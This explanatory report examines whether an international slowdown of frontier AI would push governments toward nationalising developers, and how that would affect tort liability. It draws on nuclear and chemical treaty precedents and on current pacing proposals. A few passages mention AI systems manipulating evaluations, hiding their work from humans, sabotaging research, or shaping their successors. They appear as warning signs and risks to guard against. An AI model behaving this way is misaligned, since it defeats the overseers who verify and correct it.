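# Nationalisation of Frontier AI under an International Slowdown, and What It Would Mean for Civil Liability

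## What do slowdown, nationalisation and civil liability mean here?

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most of the leading ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American and owned by private investors. People injured by their systems can in principle sue them for damages. Some current proposals would have governments agree to slow frontier AI down, and others would have the state take control of the companies. If both happened, could people harmed by AI still sue, and would it matter if they did?

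The effect on civil liability depends a good deal on how "slowdown" and "nationalisation" are defined. People use "slowdown" for anything from a company's promise to a treaty, and "nationalisation" for anything from a government owning a block of shares to a government running a wartime laboratory.

### An international slowdown

An international slowdown is an agreement among states to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The limit might be a cap on the computing power used to train a system, a pause, or a condition for continuing development, such as passing safety tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says that it does not mean halting training. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures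 Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives within a jurisdiction, which may be the United States alone or many countries. A law that held back only American companies would therefore count as pacing but not as an international slowdown.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, sets out what an international slowdown needs. Several well-resourced developers, in several countries, would have to stop or slow under the same conditions. The parties would need to agree in advance on what triggers the slowdown, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Each would also need some way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement.

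A unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops on its own, has none of this machinery. Anthropic grants that a single developer could pause immediately, but expects this to accomplish much less because it would mainly change who is in front. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking for US government help with pacing. The statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes both companies and countries as under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

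Under voluntary restraint, companies promise to limit themselves, alone or together, and no state can enforce the promise. A government may still take part. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which falls far short of a slowdown. The framework that five American state legislators requested the same month is closer to one. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, urged the developers to negotiate a common pace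 among themselves and let third parties verify it. This framework would limit speed, but the parties would be companies, and the legislators said they did not mean it to replace government action.

Not every agreement between states on AI counts as a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help build the trust that a slowdown would need, but it does not limit anyone's AI capabilities.

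### A ladder of state control

State control is any arrangement in which a government directs what a developer builds, whoever owns the developer. These arrangements can be roughly ordered from least to most government control. The examples here come from other industries, where governments have used every one of these arrangements at some time.

| Rung | What the government does | Who owns the business | Example |
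|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and licensing | Sets rules, or requires permission before a company acts | Private investors | Drug makers need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before they sell a new medicine |
| Embedded inspectors | Stations its own staff inside the company | Private investors | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
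| Compelled contracts | Orders a company to accept government work and put it first | Private investors | In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors prioritise ventilator contracts |
| Minority stakes | Acquires some of the shares | Mostly private investors | The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 |
| Temporary operation | Runs the business but leaves title with the shareholders | Private investors | Washington ran the American railroads from December 1917 to March 1920 |
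| Full ownership | Takes over the whole company or industry | The state | Britain took its coal mines into public ownership in January 1947 |
| Single state project | Gathers the work into one organisation under its own command | The state, often with private contractors | The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs |

The ladder combines ownership with control, but more of one does not always mean more of the other. Washington took its Intel shares without a board seat, so that rung gave it less say over the company's daily work than a licensing agency has over a drug maker's. A government can also give a developer drastic orders without owning any shares. In June 2026, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier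 models. The order involved no contract, but its degree of compulsion puts it near the third rung.

The lower rungs are also hard to separate from private arrangements. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR is not a government body, so for now this is voluntary restraint. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit such evaluators, which would turn the same practice into regulation.

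Writers use "nationalisation" for different rungs of the ladder. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies the word to government ownership stakes in companies that would otherwise stay private. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, means something much stronger, because he objects to AI being in private hands at all. For questions of law, it is more useful to define nationalisation narrowly, as the transfer to the state of a company's ownership or of full command over its operations. That definition covers the top three rungs, but not a 10% stake or a licence.

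Much of what this report describes is soft nationalisation, meaning state control through contracts, orders, security rules, board seats or minority stakes, without a full change of ownership. Suppose a government requires security clearances for a developer's key researchers, then puts its own representatives on the board, then makes the company apply for permits to use the most advanced chips. Each step resembles something governments already do to defence contractors or banks. Together, the steps could let officials decide who works on a system, what it is for and whether training goes ahead, while the company's shares continue to trade. The term therefore covers a gradual path to state control, which is easy to overlook if one pictures nationalisation as a new Manhattan Project.

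The term "soft nationalisation" can also be applied too broadly. Nearly every industry in a modern economy has rules, inspectors and government customers, yet few people would say that the state has softly nationalised the airlines. It is sensible to use the term only when officials start choosing what a developer builds, a choice that general safety rules leave to the developer. Even then, an injured person still has a private company to sue, although the government may have made the decision that caused the injury.

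### Civil liability

Civil liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, which the injured party enforces by suing. The branch that matters most for AI is tort law, which protects people even if they had no contract with the company that hurt them. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law. Judges have developed it case by case, and legislatures can change it.

Courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose AI, so it is still uncertain how this law would treat a frontier developer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) work through some hypothetical cases in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In the first, a company tests its new model by asking it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures, spreads to millions of machines around the world and does serious damage.

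The owners of the machines would be the plaintiffs and the company the defendant. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, the owners must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Courts look at precedent and expert opinion, and give great weight to whether the defendant broke a safety statute or ignored standard industry precautions. The harm must also have been foreseeable, but courts interpret this requirement flexibly. It would matter most if the company had released the model and a criminal had used it to make the worm. Some courts would hold the company liable for failing to install safeguards against such misuse and others would not, just as American states have already split over gun makers.

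Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Frontier AI development might conceivably qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts seldom add new activities, and that they usually stop applying strict liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. Some advocates would rather have legislatures decide. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause.

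A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss itself, such as the repair of the machines and the business lost while they were down. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) makes the unusual proposal that courts award punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a failure did limited harm but could have led to a catastrophe. His reason is that some AI disasters would be so large that no company could pay for them afterwards.

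Many defendants have an insurer, which collects premiums and pays claims up to a limit. Insurance makes it more likely that there is money for the victim. It can also affect how companies behave before anything goes wrong, if the insurer charges careless ones more. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises a talk by Weil that included a requirement for developers to carry more insurance as their models acquire more dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether insurers would sell this cover, because so little is known about the size of the risk. A government can offer an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's liabilities, but if the indemnity is free, careless companies are charged no more than careful ones.

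Liability has two purposes. It compensates victims by moving the cost of an injury to whoever caused it, and it deters harm by giving companies that expect to pay for it a reason to prevent it. For example, suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. If a company would have to pay for the accident in full, the safeguard cuts its expected liability by $20 million and is worth buying. If the company has only $200 million to lose, the safeguard cuts its expected liability by only $4 million. In purely financial terms the company should then skip it, although the public faces the same accident.

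A measure can serve one of civil liability's two purposes, compensation and deterrence, without serving the other. A compensation scheme, which pays injured people from a fund under set rules without an ordinary lawsuit, may look after victims well but leave the party that caused the harm no more careful than before. A fine may make that party more careful, but the money goes to the treasury rather than to the victims. Any substitute for lawsuits therefore has to be judged on both compensation and deterrence.

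Other bodies of law overlap with civil liability, but someone other than the injured person usually starts the proceedings. Regulation sets requirements before any harm occurs, and an agency enforces them whether or not there is a victim. In criminal law the state prosecutes, must meet a higher standard of proof and can seek a prison sentence. International law mostly governs what states owe to one another. Under its doctrine of state responsibility, a state must make good the harm done by its own wrongful acts, but the claimant is normally another state, so an injured person depends on their own government to take up the case.

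Safety regulation and tort law support each other. Breaking a safety regulation is strong evidence of negligence in a later lawsuit, while complying with it usually helps a defendant without settling the matter. van der Merwe and colleagues regard tort as a useful complement to regulation but a poor replacement for it. Victims may never learn that an AI system was involved in their loss, a judgment can take years or even decades, and some harms, such as interference in an election, are hard to treat as an injury for which a court can set damages. All of this applies while the developer is still a private company, and it is the proper baseline for judging what state control would take away.

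### The chain of claims

These ideas form an argument with three steps. The first is the claim that an international slowdown leads to state control, because governments that have promised each other to limit AI must be able to command the companies that build it. This claim is weakest where regulation would be enough, and under all four of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing American developers, the government would regulate and audit them without owning them.

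State control can weaken civil liability because a state has sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue it without its consent. Weil therefore counts the nationalisation of the major developers among the situations in which liability is a weak tool. But a legislature can remove this immunity, and lesser forms of state control leave a private defendant in place.

If both claims hold, other regimes must compensate victims and restrain the developer, as lawsuits did. It is unclear how much lawsuits would have done either, since for the largest harms even a private developer would run out of money long before it had paid its victims.

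## Why might an international slowdown lead to state control of AI developers?

No government has yet enforced an international slowdown, so the claim that one would lead to state control rests on reasoning and on comparisons with nuclear and chemical weapons. Six pressures might lead to state control. A treaty makes a state answer for its companies, other states want to inspect those companies, and inspection brings secrecy rules. A cap on capability may ruin the companies' finances, antitrust law may stop them from slowing down together, and governments may want to gather any remaining dangerous research in one place. Some of these pressures push towards more state control than others.

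### A treaty binds the state

Governments, not companies, would sign a treaty to slow AI development, so each government would need a reliable way to stop private training runs. Suppose the United States promised China that no American developer would train a model above some limit, and OpenAI trained one anyway. The United States would have broken its promise, whatever its officials knew or wanted.

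In mid-2026 the US government had no settled way to control AI developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June executive order that rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day channel for developers to show models to the federal government before release. After the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the article found it unclear who had the authority to delay or modify a release. Chinese officials can already steer companies through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, the allocation of computing power and party channels, and the article argues that this gives Beijing little reason to seize them.

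A treaty would therefore require more American law than exists now, but that law could leave AI developers privately owned. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave manufacturers such as DuPont annual production allowances and shrank them until almost all production of the main chemicals stopped in 1996. DuPont remained a private company throughout. Similarly, governments that follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, require private banks to monitor their customers and report suspicious payments, and have not had to buy the banks to do this. Having to answer for companies leads a government to use licensing and penalties, provided it can tell whether the companies obey.

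### What inspectors would need to see

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Wagman, who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, considers perfect verification impossible. The realistic aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each country is better off keeping the agreement.

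Inspectors would start with the advanced chips that train frontier models and the data centres that house them. Counting the chips is easier than finding out what they are computing, but inspectors must do both, because the same data centre can train a forbidden model or serve the customers of a permitted one. Inspectors must also consider the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. Someone can copy the weights onto a few drives and leave the original untouched, so an inspector who confirms that a model is at one site can hardly prove that there are no copies elsewhere.

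Research is harder still to observe. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a cap on computing power limits capability less over time unless inspectors also track the methods. Wagman proposes that governments agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, including AI systems doing more AI research on their own, growing attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what the systems are doing. Satellites cannot detect any of these, so inspectors would need access to a developer's internal records and would probably have to work in its offices.

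Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the step that makes pacing commitments verifiable. Wagman points out that they solve the verification problem inside a company but not between rival states. Beijing may not accept an American evaluator's word. This raises the question of whether foreign inspectors would be enough, or whether somebody other than the companies would have to own the dangerous work. Governments argued over the same question about atomic energy in 1946.

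### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. The government published their work in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

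The board concluded that an agreement between nations not to build bombs would fail if it relied on international inspection alone. Most of the steps in producing nuclear power and making a bomb were the same, and used the same mines, refineries and reactors. A country could build all of these lawfully and divert the material late, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. They would also need to know as much as the scientists they were watching, yet few able scientists would choose a career in policing others. And as long as nations ran the dangerous plants, each would want to be ahead in case the agreement collapsed.

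The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do the research on atomic explosives. Nations and private companies could still do safer work, such as making medical isotopes, under licence. This division would simplify inspection because only the Authority could lawfully separate uranium. Anyone else caught doing it would have broken the agreement, and no one would need to prove their purpose. The Authority would also do the most advanced work, which would attract good scientists who would know what a secret plant looked like. It would spread its plants among several countries so that a government seizing those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead and would alert everyone else.

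Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented a version of the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control afterwards. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority, and to foreigners owning mines and plants on Soviet territory while the Americans kept their bombs. The United States would not disarm in exchange for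 a promise alone. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never carried out because it lacked Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's terms may not have made much difference. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he probably would not have accepted the milder original proposal either.

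The board wanted international ownership because it thought national plants would keep the rivalry going. This episode is therefore weak support for governments taking over AI companies, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to do so. Congress made bomb material a federal monopoly in the summer of 1946, and that did nothing to reassure the Soviet government.

### Inspection without ownership

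Later agreements returned to inspection, which has worked better than the Acheson-Lilienthal board expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means about eight kilograms. They also inspect privately owned plants, such as the reactors of Japan's Kansai Electric Power. The company still belongs to its shareholders, but Japanese law requires it to keep records of its nuclear material and admit the inspectors.

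Until the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors missed a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, even though some of it was at a site they were already inspecting. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites, including some that a government has not declared as nuclear.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches much further into private industry. It bans all chemical weapons but lets companies make chemicals with legitimate uses, including several that are also ingredients of nerve agents or mustard gas. The treaty lists the dangerous chemicals by risk, and companies that handle more than set amounts of them report to their own government. An international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. Each member state must pass laws that bind the people and companies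 on its territory. In the United States, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiate the protections for trade secrets and lobbied for ratification.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever used this right. The convention's best-known violator was a state, Syria, which joined in 2013, declared its stocks, and used sarin again in 2017.

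### Which precedent fits AI?

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a large cluster of them uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in those accounts, but model weights can be copied without anything going missing. The IAEA also treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and there is no stable equivalent for AI because the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments could monitor even the computing power they know about.

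AI research looks much more like the problem of controlling atomic energy in 1946. Permitted and forbidden projects use the same staff and machines, and for a long time the same methods, so inspectors may again have to judge intentions. Applying the Acheson-Lilienthal report's approach to AI would mean giving a single international laboratory the sole right to do frontier research. It would not have the same effect if the United States and China each nationalised their own developers, because China could see no more of what happened in an American state laboratory than in a private one, and perhaps less.

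The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how easily a state can hide work behind an organisation it owns. After joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a state organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is little evidence of how well inspection works. Hiding work is harder at a private developer, which has customers and investors, and whose employees can resign in public. Wagman mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI.

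Verifying a slowdown requires deep access to AI developers and legal powers to compel that access. National ownership might help a government keep its own promise to slow down, since it could give developers orders directly, but ownership would do little to convince anyone else that the government was keeping that promise.

### Secrecy around what inspectors see

Inspections create a security problem because a foreign inspector who can examine a model closely enough to verify it may learn how to build one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Much of its evidence comes from anonymous insiders, so it is hard to check that every developer has been penetrated, but the concern is widespread. *Safety Features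 for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites research by the American think tank RAND, which found that developers may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help.

A slowdown could make stealing AI models more attractive, because a stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer than it does now. A government that had agreed to the slowdown would therefore have good reason to vet a developer's staff, guard its buildings, restrict publication and decide what foreign inspectors may photograph. If officials also chose which projects got secure facilities, the result would be soft nationalisation.

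Secrecy does not require public ownership. Lockheed Martin is owned by private investors, and it builds secret aircraft for the US government with cleared staff at guarded sites. Inspection and industrial secrecy can also coexist. In the early 1980s, the countries that enriched uranium in centrifuges agreed to admit IAEA inspectors to the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protected the machines' design. The Cairo Review expects American AI developers to end up in a position similar to that of defence contractors. It points out that officials could not quickly resolve the questions a direct takeover would raise about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution.

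### Companies that can no longer grow

Frontier developers have told investors to expect very fast growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion market for its products while preparing to list its shares. It had just managed two profitable quarters in a row.

Suppose a developer has borrowed $100 billion for data centres because it expects its next model to triple its revenue. A treaty then forbids that model, revenue stays flat, and the developer cannot repay its loans when they fall due. Officials might rescue it because the armed forces depend on its existing models or because its lenders would fail too. A reason more specific to AI is that creditors in a bankruptcy will want to sell the model weights to the highest bidder, which the government could prevent by buying the company.

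Several steps in this argument are weak. A slowdown that binds every developer would spare each one the cost of the next round of training and protect its current models from competition with better ones. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Critics who call the idea self-serving also assume that it would benefit the companies. If they are right, no developer will need a rescue.

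Whether a slowdown leads to state control depends largely on how severe the limit is. A somewhat slower pace might leave the developers profitable, but the halt that Barnett and Scher favour could last for decades, and few investors would wait that long. Even then, instead of taking control, a government could lend the developers money, guarantee their debts or forbid the sale of the weights. It could also take shares without taking control, as the US government did with Intel.

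### Slowing down together and antitrust law

Some developers say they would slow down if the others did. American antitrust law makes that risky to arrange, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all such subscribers in the country, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

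The plaintiffs are challenging a private agreement between the companies. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

An agreement between the developers may be hard to prove. Courts generally want evidence that competitors committed to act together, and praising the same essay doesn't show that. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case recover three times their loss, and this class might include millions of people. Even a weak suit could persuade a company's lawyers to keep its executives away from a meeting about the pace of AI development.

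Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The administration was unreceptive. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, thought that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows the administration taking a similar line. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests another structure for safety talks. Congress has been a little more open. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold,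 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill while it was under negotiation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports anonymous answers from a group of antitrust experts on whether the companies need an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a letter from the Justice Department telling companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. Only one or so would have accepted an exemption. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

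These answers are more reassuring about shared safety tests than about an agreement to limit the pace of development. Another of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument as the society.

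The state could protect developers from antitrust suits without buying them. If a statute orders every developer to slow down, subscribers have no private agreement to challenge. Officials can also supervise talks between developers. In 2020 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, with antitrust protection and federal officials in charge of the meetings. A similar arrangement for AI would have officials present when companies decide how fast to proceed, which would be a real step towards state control even though the companies would keep their owners.

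### One project for the dangerous research

Even under a strict slowdown, someone would probably still study dangerous models, if only to learn how to make them safe. One site is easier to inspect than twenty, and one set of weights is easier to guard. Hastings-Woodhouse examines what a single American project under direct federal control would need. The design includes a board with legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models, pauses that technical staff can trigger, and a team working on ways to verify international agreements. Barnett and Scher accept that a national project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous systems, but they still rate its risks of war and loss of control as high, largely because they assume the project is racing.

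Other treaties have concentrated dangerous work in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the most dangerous chemicals almost entirely to research, medicine and defence against attack. A country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total and, with limited exceptions for small quantities, must make them in one small facility. The government must approve the facility but need not own it. Governments went further with smallpox, agreeing after eradication to keep the remaining virus in only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia. Both are state-owned, and the World Health Organization inspects them.

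The smallpox arrangement seems the more likely model for AI. A company holding the only permitted frontier project would have an extraordinary monopoly, and a government would be very unlikely to leave it in private hands without control over the work. But the state could take over only that work. A developer might hand its most advanced models and some of its researchers to the public project and keep selling older models. People harmed by those older models would still have a private company to sue.

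### Nationalising in order to race

Governments may also take over AI developers to go faster than a rival, rather than to slow down. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. Harris and Harris describe how a national project might be set up, with secure new data centres and intelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. They think the first country to build and control AI far beyond human ability could gain a permanent advantage.

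A slowdown that both sides trusted would remove much of this motive. The Cairo Review argues that a framework including China would give the two governments another way to deal with dangerous models before their security services decide that only state control is safe. Barnett and Scher treat an international halt and an American national project as separate futures, and expect governments to become more involved even if neither happens. The effect of a slowdown has to be measured against that trend, and it could bring more inspectors and permits while still making it less likely that a government seizes a company.

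Distrust between governments could encourage state control. Wagman describes the danger that Beijing restrains its developers while believing that American ones are secretly advancing. Each government might then keep its own team ready to resume work the day the agreement fails. The Acheson-Lilienthal board feared that nations would do much the same with atomic plants. Military demand for AI would also continue. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute arose without a slowdown, and a cap on future models would not settle who controls existing ones.

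### Ownership or supervision?

The strongest case for state ownership under a slowdown is a single project for dangerous research, but even that would mean taking over an activity more than a whole company. A financial collapse could also lead to a government buy-out, but only if the limits on AI development were severe and the government rejected cheaper remedies. Treaty duties, verification, secrecy and antitrust law all lead to supervision. Together they could give officials enough control over what developers build to count as soft nationalisation. This is therefore the most likely result of an international slowdown, while full state ownership is more likely to result from a race without a slowdown.

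## How much state control do the current slowdown proposals require?

Nearly all the main proposals for slowing frontier AI leave the developers in private ownership. They differ on who decides what a developer may train, and some would impose extensive state control over that decision.

### Limits the companies would help to set

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own figures. He argued that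 perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. If he is right, companies could technically comply with such an agreement while their systems kept improving.

The OpenAI proposal on its own falls below the ladder's first rung, because the parties are companies and no state enforces the limits. Even this plan probably needs a government to approve the talks or put the limits into law, because of antitrust law.

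The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July gave government a larger but vague role. As the AI Futures Project quotes them, they want Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. A government could do that by funding verification research and sending diplomats to talks. The tools would give governments the option of slowing down later, but the request specifies no limit, inspector or penalty.

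Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law impedes such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

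In November Amodei added an outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also govern the overall pace of frontier development and set speed limits to stop companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. The five principles do not include liability or a pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

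Most of this falls on the two lowest rungs of state control, regulation and embedded inspectors. Amodei had already called in June for a government power to stop dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That power would be close to licensing. The speed limits would require more control over a developer than product licensing usually does, because to enforce them someone would have to decide how much of the developer's research its own models may do.

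### Four ways to regulate American developers

The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals would apply only in the United States at first, though the group wants them to grow into an international arrangement. It believes the government could start implementing them with almost no preparation. It also expects American limits to slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from would be less capable and the methods they could steal would be worse.

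The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power for external inference (running models for customers), leaving none to improve the models. The group regards this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

A milder rule would set minimum shares for how a developer uses its computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research done in the open. A company with a million chips would then have 50,000 left for private research. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. They would not have to judge whether a given experiment improves safety or capability, because the company would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, and so would gain little by using that share to advance capability. The government would measure the models'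 capabilities over time and adjust the percentages.

As an alternative to minimum shares, the group offers a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and postpone the day when a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to suit itself.

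The group would most like a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely a company was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the government might require the estimate to stay below 1% a month. A company could then choose how to become safer, for instance by using algorithms that are ten times less efficient but easier to trust. However, nobody can yet measure such a risk with much confidence, and the group concedes that subjective assessments leave more room for government malice or incompetence. The example limit is also permissive, since a company that ran a 1% risk every month would reach about 11% over a year.

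All four options amount to regulation backed by inspection. Under the minimum shares, officials would take away a developer's discretion over 95% of its most valuable equipment, but they would not choose its projects. The risk cap could involve more control in practice, because an assessor who rejects a model's safety case has more or less decided that the company can't build it. Injured people would still have a private company to sue under any of the four.

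### A deal that keeps the companies private

The most detailed plan for an international slowdown with private developers is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

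The two governments would first make nearly all of the world's AI computing power visible to each other. Existing companies would go on training models in data centres that both governments audit, but they would have to stay under a capability ceiling that the governments raise over the years. The companies would also have to publish what goes on in the data centres that train frontier models, including the models' designs and training methods. This is supposed to speed up safety research and make cheating easier to notice. It would also spread know-how, so that companies in several countries reach a similar level.

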